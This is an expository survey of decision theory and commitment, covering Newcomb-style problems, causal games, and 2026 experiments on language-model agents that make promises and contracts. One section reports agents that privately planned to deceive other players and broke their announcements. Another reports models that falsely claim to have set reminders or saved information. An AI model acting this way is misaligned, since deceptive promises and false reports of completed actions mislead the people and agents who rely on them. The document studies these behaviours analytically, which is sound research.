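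Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered another defence in 2004. They argued that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. On this view, the hitchhiker lacks an enforceable contract, but nothing is wrong with his reasoning. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

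The defence is weakest when it is too late for the agent to bind itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a blackmailer who has a copy of an AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million to stop it. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. He knows the system can still rewrite itself before he decides, but he predicts its behaviour from the original code.

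A system that follows causal decision theory sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse to pay. Its new code can't affect the copy that the blackmailer is studying, so if that copy would pay, the blackmail will happen anyway. The system would then rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid being changed into a system that refuses. Choosing by policy doesn't solve this problem on its own. They point out that a system that compares policies only by their causal effects would still pay, because it treats the copy as independent of itself. To refuse, the system must also reason that the copy runs the same algorithm and so will reach the same conclusion. The blackmailer then foresees the refusal and doesn't blackmail it.

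### Acting on a plan after the benefit has arrived

The main objection to choosing by policy is that once the hitchhiker has reached town, paying can't make his rescue any more likely to have happened. If he cares only about his own payoff, he gives up $1,000 for nothing by paying. Unlike an employer bound to a hiring rule, who may regret having to follow it, the hitchhiker can walk away.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that hitchhikers who would leave without paying rarely reach town. This is true of hitchhikers in general, but the one in town already knows he was rescued. When a functional decision theorist sees a full box and considers taking both boxes, it imagines a situation in which the box is probably empty. A critic can fairly ask why the agent should base its choice on that imagined situation when it can see the money.

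Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent's reasoning and the prediction of it are like two calculators working on the same sum. If we imagine one calculator giving a different answer, we should imagine the other giving that answer too. So if the agent supposes that it takes both boxes, it must also suppose that the predictor foresaw this.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing without this idea. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even though the ball has already gone. They argue that a rational person's intentions fit together over time, so the final choice belongs to a process that began before the prediction. Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. That is true, but a good predictor will also foresee many of these changes of mind.

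Causal decision theorists also deny that the winnings prove anything, because they say Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Wolfgang Schwarz reverses the example in a case called Newcomb's Revenge, where the million goes to agents disposed to take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what it expects agents to do, and any agent can choose to take one box. If the reversed reward depended on the choice at hand, a policy-choosing agent would take both boxes to get it. The reversed case is a problem for such an agent only if the reward depends on what the agent would do in some other situation.

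### Which dependence is in play

Two equally accurate predictors can require different graphs. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predicts whatever most people in that category have done before. The category influences both the agent's rule and the prediction, but no arrow runs from the rule to the prediction. An agent that committed itself to taking one box would therefore lose $1,000 without changing the prediction, unless the predictor also took the commitment into account.

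A policy-choosing agent with this graph takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist does, though it might take one if it thought that the others in its category reasoned exactly as it does. An evidential decision theorist takes one box if it doesn't know how its category usually chooses. In an example Neal discusses, a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only whether she was a philosophy student, and that nearly all such students take both boxes. Before choosing, she can work out that the opaque box is empty, so her choice gives her no new evidence about what it contains.

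Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real participant. Suppose each is equally likely, and the simulation cares about what the real participant gets. Taking one box then causes a gain of $1,000,000 half the time and a loss of $1,000 the other half, so even a causal decision theorist takes one box.

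The theories therefore differ most about predictors like the driver, who judges what kind of person the hitchhiker is without fully simulating him. An experimenter could, in principle, find out which kind of predictor is involved. MacDermott and colleagues describe the data each theory needs: observations of what agents choose, random assignment of acts that the predictor can't foresee, or random assignment of rules. The next table gives the average winnings with a 99% accurate predictor when half of the participants would take one box if left alone.

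| What the experimenter does | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Watches people choose | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Assigns acts after the prediction | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Assigns rules before the prediction, which depends on the rule | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Assigns rules before the prediction, which depends on the category | $500,000 | $501,000 |

No such experiment exists for the logical dependence that functional decision theorists rely on. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma, each getting 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If changing a program's rule means changing that copy alone, the other copy behaves as before, and defecting gives a higher payoff. If it means changing what the shared code computes, both copies change together, and cooperating gives a higher payoff. MacDermott and colleagues note that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how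 an agent would discover such logical effects from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

People who agree on the graph and the numbers can still disagree about which numbers should guide the choice. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes imposing each theory on a whole population and comparing the results. But in Newcomb's problem, which theory does better can depend on when the population adopts it. People who learn to take one box before the predictor examines them average $990,000, while those who learn it afterwards each end up with $1,000 less than if they had taken both.

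## Language-model agents that make promises and sign contracts

The analysis in the previous cases assumes that agents choose best responses. AI systems that act for people may not, and in 2026 several research groups measured what such systems do when they can make promises or sign contracts. The systems were language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to write more of it. A researcher can make a language model an agent in a game by giving it the rules in words and reading its choice from its reply.

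In a causal game, an unenforced promise adds an object-level variable for the message, with an arrow into the decision of everyone who hears it. No arrow runs from the message to anyone's payoff, and the speaker's decision rule keeps all its incoming arrows, so the speaker can still take whichever action it prefers. An enforced contract instead changes the payoff tables, as the house-buyer's bet did, or fixes part of a decision rule.

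### Announcements that bind nobody

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan that included its intended action and what it would announce. The agents then made public announcements one after another, each seeing the earlier ones, and finally chose their actions. Afterwards they saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

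The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Shi and colleagues count a commitment as broken whenever an agent's action differs from its announcement. The table gives the share of broken commitments when all five agents in a group ran on the same model. Each figure covers 1,000 decisions.

| Game | What each agent chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
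| Diner's dilemma | a cheap or an expensive dish, when all five split the bill equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | to go out or stay in, when going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the commons | a catch of 0 to 5 fish, when a total above 15 leaves everyone with nothing | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | whether to volunteer, when everyone loses 5 if nobody does | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
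| Public goods | how many of 5 tokens to put into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | an effort from 0 to 5, when the reward depends on the lowest effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Every model is honest in some cases and dishonest in others. Llama's rate varies the most, from 10% to 99%. Shi and colleagues write that the same model ranges from 0% to 98.6%, but this combines Claude's lowest rate with Llama's highest.

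In the diner's dilemma, the expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner that orders the expensive dish enjoys it 5 more and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only a fifth of that increase, or 1.2. It therefore gains 3.8 whatever the others order. If every diner orders the expensive dish, each gets 2, whereas each would get 3 if they all ordered the cheap one. A diner's announcement that it will order the cheap dish carries little information, because it wants the others to order cheaply whichever dish it plans to order.

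The GPT agents announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. The Llama agents broke their commitments even more often, but they announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones, so each got 2.99. The Claude agents nearly always ordered the expensive dish. All their announcements were false in the first round, but only 6% were false in the second, because by then they were announcing the expensive dish.

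A falling rate of broken commitments can therefore accompany more cooperation or almost none. In the public goods game, GPT's rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, while its average payoff fell from 5.12 to 5.03. Agents get 5 if nobody contributes, so by the last round the GPT agents were mostly keeping commitments to contribute almost nothing. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8%, while its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, closer to the 7.50 that agents get if everyone contributes everything.

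Announcements are more useful in the weakest-link game, where an agent earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If the other four choose an effort of 5, an agent earns 5 by matching them and less otherwise. So if the others believe an agent's announcement, the agent earns the most by keeping its word. All five Claude agents announced the maximum effort and chose it every time, while the GPT agents averaged 0.62 and the Llama agents 2.44. The announcements don't need a binding device here because they only help the agents settle on one of several equilibria.

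### Did the agents plan to break their word?

In nearly all the broken commitments in the diner's dilemma, the agent had written down a different action in its private plan before it made its announcement. The same was true of 79% of broken commitments across all 18 combinations of model and game. The exception was GPT in the volunteer's dilemma, where the figure was 4.5%. In that game, GPT usually announced the action it had planned, then switched after hearing the others.

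A written plan is weaker evidence of intent than it may appear. Shi and colleagues point out that the model generates the plan as text, which may not reflect how it reaches its choice. Their instructions also make the plan and the action likely to agree, because they ask the agent separately what it will do and what it will say in public, then show it its own plan again when it makes its final choice. An agent that merely follows its notes will look as if it had intended to deceive from the start. Still, the agents often wrote plans to mislead the others and carried them out, though nobody had told them to deceive.

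"Commitment" is also a strong word for these announcements. The agents were asked to announce their "intended actions", with no mention of promises. They were also told that they should maximise their own outcome and that the final choice was private.

When a single Llama agent announced first in the diner's dilemma, it averaged 0.82 in a group with four GPT agents, who averaged 2.37, and 0.02 in a group with four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. Groups that mixed GPT and Claude had no such gap. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk, meaning statements that don't directly affect payoffs or bind the speaker.

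Their own figures don't fit this explanation well. Llama lost more among the Claude agents, whose announcements were false only 14% of the time, than among the GPT agents, whose announcements were false 79% of the time. In all-Llama groups, agents heard one another announce expensive orders and ordered cheaply anyway. Llama's losses show that a cooperative agent can do badly among selfish ones, but not that Llama misunderstood a promise.

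### Promises that nobody could keep

A chatbot that answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to do so, because it won't run again until the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for a promise of a later action that nothing in the agent's tools or set-up can carry out. In a causal game, the promised action would have no decision variable, whereas a diner that announces a cheap order is at least able to place one. The user is like a follower that responds to a faked commitment, and may not set an alarm because the chatbot has promised a reminder.

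They also count two related failures. In one, the agent claims to have done something that it hasn't, such as saving a preference. In the other, it has the right tool and promises the action but doesn't use the tool. A scheduling tool is a simple binding device because a reminder, once set, will go off regardless of what the agent would write the next day.

The benchmark has 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and things to remember for next time. Tang and colleagues tried them on four small models that anyone can download (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B), with different sets of tools. When the instructions said nothing about what the agent could do after its reply, the models failed at these rates:

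| Tools available | Replies that fail |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

When no tools were available, 37.2% of replies contained an empty commitment and 8.7% contained a false claim to have done something. A much larger and newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of its replies. It usually said it couldn't do what the user asked, or explained how the user could do it.

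Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies on the small models: giving the model facts about its situation, such as that it runs only when the user sends a message; instructing it to use the right tool or say no; and having a checking program flag bad replies for the model to rewrite. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
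|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helps a model that can't keep its promises, but doesn't make a model with a scheduler use it. Rewriting removes the promise, so the user knows that nobody has arranged anything, but it doesn't set the missing reminder either.

The headline failure rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. Just over half came from templates the researchers wrote, and without tools the models failed on 51.7% of these. They failed on 26.2% of the requests drawn from real voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer support. The checker also flagged some replies that human readers considered acceptable. If none of those count as failures, the overall rate without tools is still at least 31.5%.

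Tang and colleagues tested single replies in English with simulated tools. They checked whether the agent used a suitable tool, but not whether it set the right time. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the replies, including its own. The study's results concern agents that misstate what they can do. A model that avoids this mistake may still break a promise when breaking it is advantageous.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

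*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last with and without written reasoning before its answer. Each model was told to maximise its own points. The models played in every possible combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

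One of the four games is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The arrangements work in this game as follows.

- **Repetition.** The same two agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time. If each would punish a defection by defecting for ever, an agent expects 2/0.2 = 10 in total from cooperating and 3 + 0.8 × 1/0.2 = 7 from defecting.
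- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round but see how their new partner has behaved. One version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediator.** Agents may hand their choice to a mediator with a published plan. It might cooperate for both if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than playing for oneself.
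- **Contract.** Agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose a lone defector must pay the other agent 1.5. Each then gets 1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other does (2 instead of 1.5, or 1.5 instead of 1).

In the mechanised graph, a mediator replaces the decision rule of each agent that delegates with one that depends on who else has delegated. The matching programs in a program equilibrium work in much the same way. Repetition and reputation let later decisions depend on past actions, as the defender's reputation did.

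Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium. Defecting throughout is still an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict what agents will do. The other three games were a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two agents name prices and the agent with the lower price earns a bonus. The next table averages the results over all four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

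| Arrangement | All models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts scored highest, but the margins of error for contracts and mediators overlap. Reputation did poorly, and did worse with more information. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, although reputation is meant to reward cooperation.

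The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best. The models don't learn. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 0.24 with mediators because it often failed to delegate, so few users keep it in the simulation. The near-perfect scores therefore describe a population in which few users still have the weakest models.

The agents had to write the contracts and the mediators' plans. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and each could then accept or ignore the winning proposal. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. The contracts that agents proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the others did, 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, every model except Claude proposed such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time.

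### Contracts in code and in conversation

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder task, in which agents have to work out what to put in a contract. Two agents cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, an agent must give up a chip of the same colour. Each agent starts with two green chips, but the rest of one agent's chips are all red and the rest of the other's are all blue. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

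Without a contract, agents could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. On average, they failed to make 32% of these payments. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, with GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen-3-235B in between. Some of these failures may have been involuntary, because an agent could have run out of chips.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game started:

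| Contract | What the agents agree | How the terms take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, in code | which squares each will pay for | the game program moves the chips, and an agent that can't supply one scores 0 |
| Squares, in conversation | the same | a judge model rereads the negotiation every turn and decides whether it covers the move |
| Points, in code | how many points, up to 20, each gives the other for reaching the goal | the game program moves the points at the end |

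The two contracts about squares fix part of an agent's decision rule, because the agent no longer chooses whether to pay. The contract about points changes the payoffs but leaves agents free to choose every move.

Contracts in code raised the agents' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a contract in code, and 46% with a contract made in conversation. An enforced contract can therefore leave agents worse off than no contract.

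The conversational contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, roughly 1.3 for each agent. Agents therefore usually needed to make another deal during the game, but those with conversational contracts made only 0.7 deals per game, compared with 1.4 for those with coded contracts. When they turned down a deal, they cited the contract as the reason 94% of the time, even though it didn't cover everything they needed. Wyse and colleagues report that the judge was highly accurate, which suggests that the agents' trust in an incomplete contract did more harm than the judge's misreadings. The judge, Qwen-3-235B, was also one of the six models playing, so in some games it interpreted agreements between copies of itself.

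On other boards, one agent could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. Contracts in code raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger agent's. A contract about points could benefit both. For example, the stronger agent might be able to reach the goal alone in six moves and score 70, while the weaker one needs a single chip. If the stronger agent supplies the chip in return for 20 points, it ends with 65 + 20 = 85 and the weaker one with 75 − 20 = 55, instead of 0. In practice, the agents often agreed on an equal number of squares each, which ignored the stronger agent's advantage, or on payments in only one direction.

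Every agent played against a copy of itself, and all models except GPT-4.1 played each board once under each kind of contract. The results therefore give little evidence about contracts between different models, where agents are most likely to need them.

### Commitments that are easier or harder to leave

Contracts can also differ in how tightly they bind. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies this in three simulated financial settings. In the first, fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. The bank can survive if they stay, but each withdrawal forces it to sell assets at a discount, which gives the others more reason to withdraw. In the second, eight creditors decide whether to demand repayment from a borrower or wait. In the third, fifteen investors decide whether to back a project that needs fourteen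 of them.

Fu and colleagues tested seven models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families, with a single model filling every role in each run. Without commitments, 77% of the banks failed, 83% of the borrowers defaulted and 23% of the projects never launched. They then introduced three kinds of voluntary commitment. The figures in the last two columns are on a scale from 0 to 1 and combine all three settings.

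| Commitment | How an agent can leave | Early participation | Payoff of the bank, borrower or founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at any time | none | 0.35 |
| Paid promise to stay, offered by the bank, borrower or founder | not until it expires | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Unpaid agreement, offered by the same party | after one round's notice | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Coalition that the participants organise | after giving notice, with no return | 0.60 | 0.67 |

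All three arrangements helped on average in every setting. Coalitions worked best for the projects and for the banks, whose failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. The unpaid agreement worked best for the borrowers. The paid promise is the most binding, but only about half as many agents joined it early. Fu and colleagues found that commitments worked when many agents made them before others had started to leave. In the graph, each depositor's best decision rule depends on the other depositors' rules, so a few unbreakable promises may help less than many promises that agents can leave with notice.

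These results don't show that weaker commitments are better, because the arrangements also differ in who proposes them, whether anyone gets paid, and what the participants can see. Coalition members learn who else has joined and how much money they have committed, while agents without commitments can't communicate at all. Some of the benefit may come from this information.

The way agents choose may also exaggerate both the bank's failures and the benefit of commitment. Each agent reports a probability of withdrawing, and the program makes a random draw to decide whether it does. A depositor that reports 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing within twelve rounds, even if it would always have stayed when asked for a single answer. A commitment prevents these random withdrawals, so it makes the bank safer even if the agent is no more inclined to stay.

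### What stands in for a real binding device

In the contract experiments, the program that runs the game moves the chips, deducts the points or blocks the withdrawal. Like the do-operator, it enforces the terms at no cost and without fail. The experiments therefore show how agents behave when they can rely on enforcement, but don't test whether anyone could provide it.

Like the defender's binding device, a contract can work even if enforcement sometimes fails. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation remains the better choice only if the chance of enforcement is above 2/3 when the payment is 1.5, or above 1/3 when it is 3. But a real agent may have no money of its own to pay with. Wyse and colleagues also point out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so these agents may lack the stable reputation that would otherwise keep them honest. They leave renegotiation, different strengths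 of enforcement and the cost of making contracts to later work.

It is also hard to separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of the discussion that comes with it. Agents with a contract have discussed what to do, and the main comparisons don't include agents that negotiate the same contract and then find that it isn't enforced. The announcements in Shi and colleagues' public goods game are a rough substitute for that comparison. With talk alone, the GPT-5.2 agents obtained 6% of the possible gain from cooperating, the Llama agents 15% and the Claude agents 24%. In CoopEval, GPT-5.2 scored 0.83 with contracts, averaged over four games. This suggests that enforcement matters much more than talk, although the games, group sizes and opponents were different.

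The agents' instructions explain some of their behaviour. The strategic games told agents to maximise their own score, so selfish play is a sign that they followed instructions. Shi and colleagues gave their agents no explicit instructions about what an announcement means, and they propose testing agents that have them. In Tang and colleagues' tests, giving models without tools a short paragraph of facts removed nearly half of their failures. A deployed agent instructed to keep its word could behave quite differently from any of these agents.

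Newer models seem to rely more on enforcement and make better use of it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time in most of CoopEval's games without any arrangement, while the newer models nearly always defected. With contracts, GPT-4o scored 0.45 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.83. But this compares only two models from the same company, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored just 0.56 with contracts because it was sometimes too generous to partners that defected. GPT-6.1 Sol rarely promised what it couldn't do, but Tang and colleagues didn't test it in a game where it could gain by breaking a promise.

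## Three designs for AI agents that bind themselves

In the contract experiments, a program outside the agents enforced the terms. Three other proposals build the commitment into an agent by changing how it learns, which actions it can still take, or what it can remember.

| Design | Bound agent | Binding device | Who can tell | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered team member | one agent in a team that learns together | an extra reward and an extra input from the designer | its teammates, from its behaviour during training | simulated games |
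| Robot with labelled buttons | the robot | none specified: the robot simply loses its other options | the person at the buttons | a worked example and a proof |
| Agent that forgets | the agent that erases what it has learned | sealed hardware | anyone who can check what the hardware is running | worked examples |

### A team that adapts to one member

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Agents that learn together as a team can settle into a poor equilibrium. A designer could guide every agent towards a better one, but this is often impractical, for example with all the cars at a busy junction. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead guide a single agent and rely on the others to adapt to it.

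For example, two logistics companies share a warehouse, and each can program its robots to save space or to move goods quickly. Company A's payoff is listed first.

| | B saves space | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A goes fast | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both companies saving space is an equilibrium, and so is both going fast. B does better to save space if A does so with a probability of at least 2/5, so fixing A's policy at saving space leads B to do the same, and each company gets 9. Unlike the leader in the two-by-two game, A has no reason to switch once B has responded, so the binding only has to last until B has adapted.

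Liu and colleagues turn this intervention into a training procedure:

1. The designer chooses one agent and an extra goal that doesn't conflict with the team's task.
2. The designer adds a small neural network to that agent. It takes in the agent's observations and a score for the extra goal, and sends a signal to the part of the agent that chooses actions.
3. The chosen agent receives the team's reward plus its score for the extra goal. Its teammates receive only the team's reward.
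4. All the agents learn at the same time.

The aim is to find the signal σ that maximises

P(U = u* | do(σ)) = Σ P(U = u* | π) · P(π | do(σ)),

where u* is the desired total payoff and the sum runs over every set of policies π that the agents might settle on. The signal works through the second factor, by making the agents more likely to settle on some policies than on others. Liu and colleagues prove that a best signal exists under a continuity condition, but not that training will find it.

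The procedure changes the chosen agent's payoffs and observations and lets the agent keep learning, whereas do(Π₁ = π₁) would fix its decision rule. In the warehouse example, A loses 2 by saving space when B goes fast. A bonus of more than 2 for saving space would therefore make that A's best action whatever B did, leaving only the good equilibrium. With a bonus of 1, both companies could still settle on going fast.

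Liu and colleagues argue that guiding one agent with an extra reward removes the cycle between the agents' decision rules, which makes it easier for agents that learn separately to reach an equilibrium. The cycle does disappear if the reward is large enough to determine that agent's behaviour by itself. With a smaller reward, the agent's best rule can still depend on what its teammates do, so the cycle can remain.

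### Tests of the training procedure

In one test, three simulated agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding, and the chosen agent earned extra reward for approaching a particular landmark. The other test used the card game Hanabi, in which two partners see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. Good players rely on conventions, and the designers rewarded one player for following "5 Save", which gives priority to hints about fives because each suit has only one five. The player lost a point whenever it gave a different hint while its partner held a five without knowing it.

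Liu and colleagues ran each test five times and compared the procedure with several alternatives.

| Alternative | How guiding one agent compared |
|---|---|
| No guidance | agents that learned separately did about as well on the team's task as unguided agents with centralised training |
| Extra reward without the added network | both reached the extra goal, but the added network improved performance on the team's task |
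| Guiding every agent | similar on the team's task, but guiding everyone often missed the extra goal |
| Two older methods that reward every agent | better on the team's task |

The comparison with the older methods is uneven because they received no human knowledge about landmarks or conventions, and the researchers ran one of them with only one of its two components. A comparison with guiding every agent is fairer because that approach uses the same kind of added network.

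Liu and colleagues also take the high convention scores in Hanabi as strong evidence that the players reached the preferred equilibrium. But the score measures whether the guided player follows a convention it is rewarded for following. To show an equilibrium, the researchers would have to check that neither player could do better by changing only its own policy.

The designer also has to know in advance how the agents affect one another, and the researchers chose the guided agent by hand. The extra goal can't conflict with the team's task, so the tests provide little evidence about commitments that an agent would later regret.

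### Steering an agent towards what a person wants

An earlier paper from the same group, *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), applies the intervention to people and their AI assistants. It starts with a household robot that can cook or help take out the rubbish. The person can do the job with the robot or hire someone. The robot's payoff comes first.

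| | Person does the job | Person hires help |
|---|---|---|
| Robot helps | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Robot cooks | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the person expects the robot to cook, the person's best choice is to hire help, and the robot's best response is then to cook. Fixing the robot's policy at helping gives each of them a payoff of 2.

To find such a policy in larger games, the designer tries candidate policies for the AI agent, lets the other agents learn their best responses to each one, and estimates how often the desired outcome follows. The designer then shifts towards the policies that worked best. The other agents have to relearn their responses each time because a small change in policy can change the best response abruptly. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, if one player becomes slightly less likely to play rock, the opponent has a reason to stop playing paper altogether. An intervention can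 even leave a game with no equilibrium in pure strategies.

Tests with language models show that the outcome depends heavily on whose wishes the assistant takes into account. In a bargaining game, an assistant helped the buyer make fixed offers, and the average price fell from 46 to about 40, the seller's cost. The buyer gained almost exactly what the seller lost, so the intervention favoured the buyer instead of helping both sides reach a better equilibrium.

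In another test, a chatbot answered questions while trying to get the user to say "banana", a word that stood for private information. A second assistant was supposed to protect the user. With guidance, it promised to say the word if the chatbot answered well. GPT-4 rated how informative the answers were:

| Topic | No guidance | Guidance written by a person | Guidance learned by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
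| Science | 1.0 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Cooking | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Fitness | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Pet care | 7.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 |

The learned guidance helped greatly on two topics and hardly at all on the others. The scores also don't measure whether the user's information stayed private. To keep its promise, the assistant would have to reveal the word it was meant to protect, but a chatbot that expected it to break the promise would have no reason to answer.

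In both papers, a designer binds the agent. The agent doesn't decide whether to commit, so the results don't show when an agent would choose to bind itself.

### A robot that labels its buttons

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot that does make this choice. The robot tries to increase people's power, which depends on how many different goals they could reach. It never tries to guess which goal a person actually has.

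For each possible goal g, let V(g) be the probability that the person would reach it if they wanted it. The robot adds these up as

X = Σ V(g)^ζ,

and the person's power is log₂ X. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so one certain option counts for more than two options that each work half the time. Heitzig and Potham use ζ = 2 in their simulation. A person who can reliably choose between two outcomes then has X = 2, or one bit of power.

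In one commitment game, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and can press button 1 or button 2. The robot moves first. It can do one of the tasks straight away, wait for the person to press a button, or commit to a meaning for each button, such as A for button 1 and B for button 2. If the robot waits without committing, it can still do either task after the person presses a button.

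The table shows X for ζ = 2, leaving aside the person's option to press nothing.

| Robot's first move | Chance that the person gets what they want | X |
|---|---|---|
| Does A | 100% if they want A, 0% if they want B | 1 |
| Waits, then responds to the button | 50% | 0.5 |
| Commits, and the person presses the right button 60% of the time | 60% | 0.72 |
| Commits, and the person presses the right button 90% of the time | 90% | 1.62 |
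| Commits, and the person never makes a mistake | 100% | 2 |

Waiting does badly because the person doesn't know what the buttons do and has to press one at random. The robot commits if it thinks the probability that the person will press the right button is above 2^(−1/ζ), which is about 71% when ζ = 2 and 79% when ζ = 3. Below that threshold, the best choice by this measure is to do one of the tasks without asking.

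The robot is a leader that acts last, like the employer with the automated hiring rule. It observes which button the person presses before it acts, so its commitment can depend on the button, and an ordinary decision rule is enough. But it gives up much less than the employer does. Either labelling is equally good for the person, and the robot has no reason to break its commitment after the person presses a button. If the person believed the label, it would work as well as an unbreakable commitment.

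The robot favours committing largely because it assumes that the person expects the worst from any action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say that they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. In this game, the person would press at random even without such pessimism, because an unlabelled button gives no information. In other games, a person might predict the robot's behaviour well enough without a commitment, and the robot would then overestimate how much committing helps.

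Heitzig and Potham also prove a more general result. Suppose one person interacts with the robot, both choose perfectly, and the robot can commit at the start to any policy that doesn't randomise. An optimal choice for the robot is to commit at once to the policy it would have followed anyway. Its behaviour stays the same, and a person who knows what it will do can reach each goal at least as often. They assume that committing carries no penalty, that the robot can explain its whole policy and that its model of the world is correct.

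In their computer experiment, the robot learned in all five runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the person's way in a small simulated room. This shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour, but the experiment didn't test commitments, so the support for commitment comes from the worked example and the theorem.

### Forgetting as a way to commit

An agent can also bind itself by giving up information that it would later misuse. Schlegel and Sun model this with an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. An agent can take the pill once, and the other agents see it do so. Afterward, the agent remembers taking the pill but can't recover what it forgot.

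In a causal game, forgetting deletes the arrow from an observation into a later decision. The agent still chooses a best response, but it has to act the same way in situations it can no longer tell apart. It doesn't have to carry out a policy it regrets, because it no longer has the information that would cause the regret.

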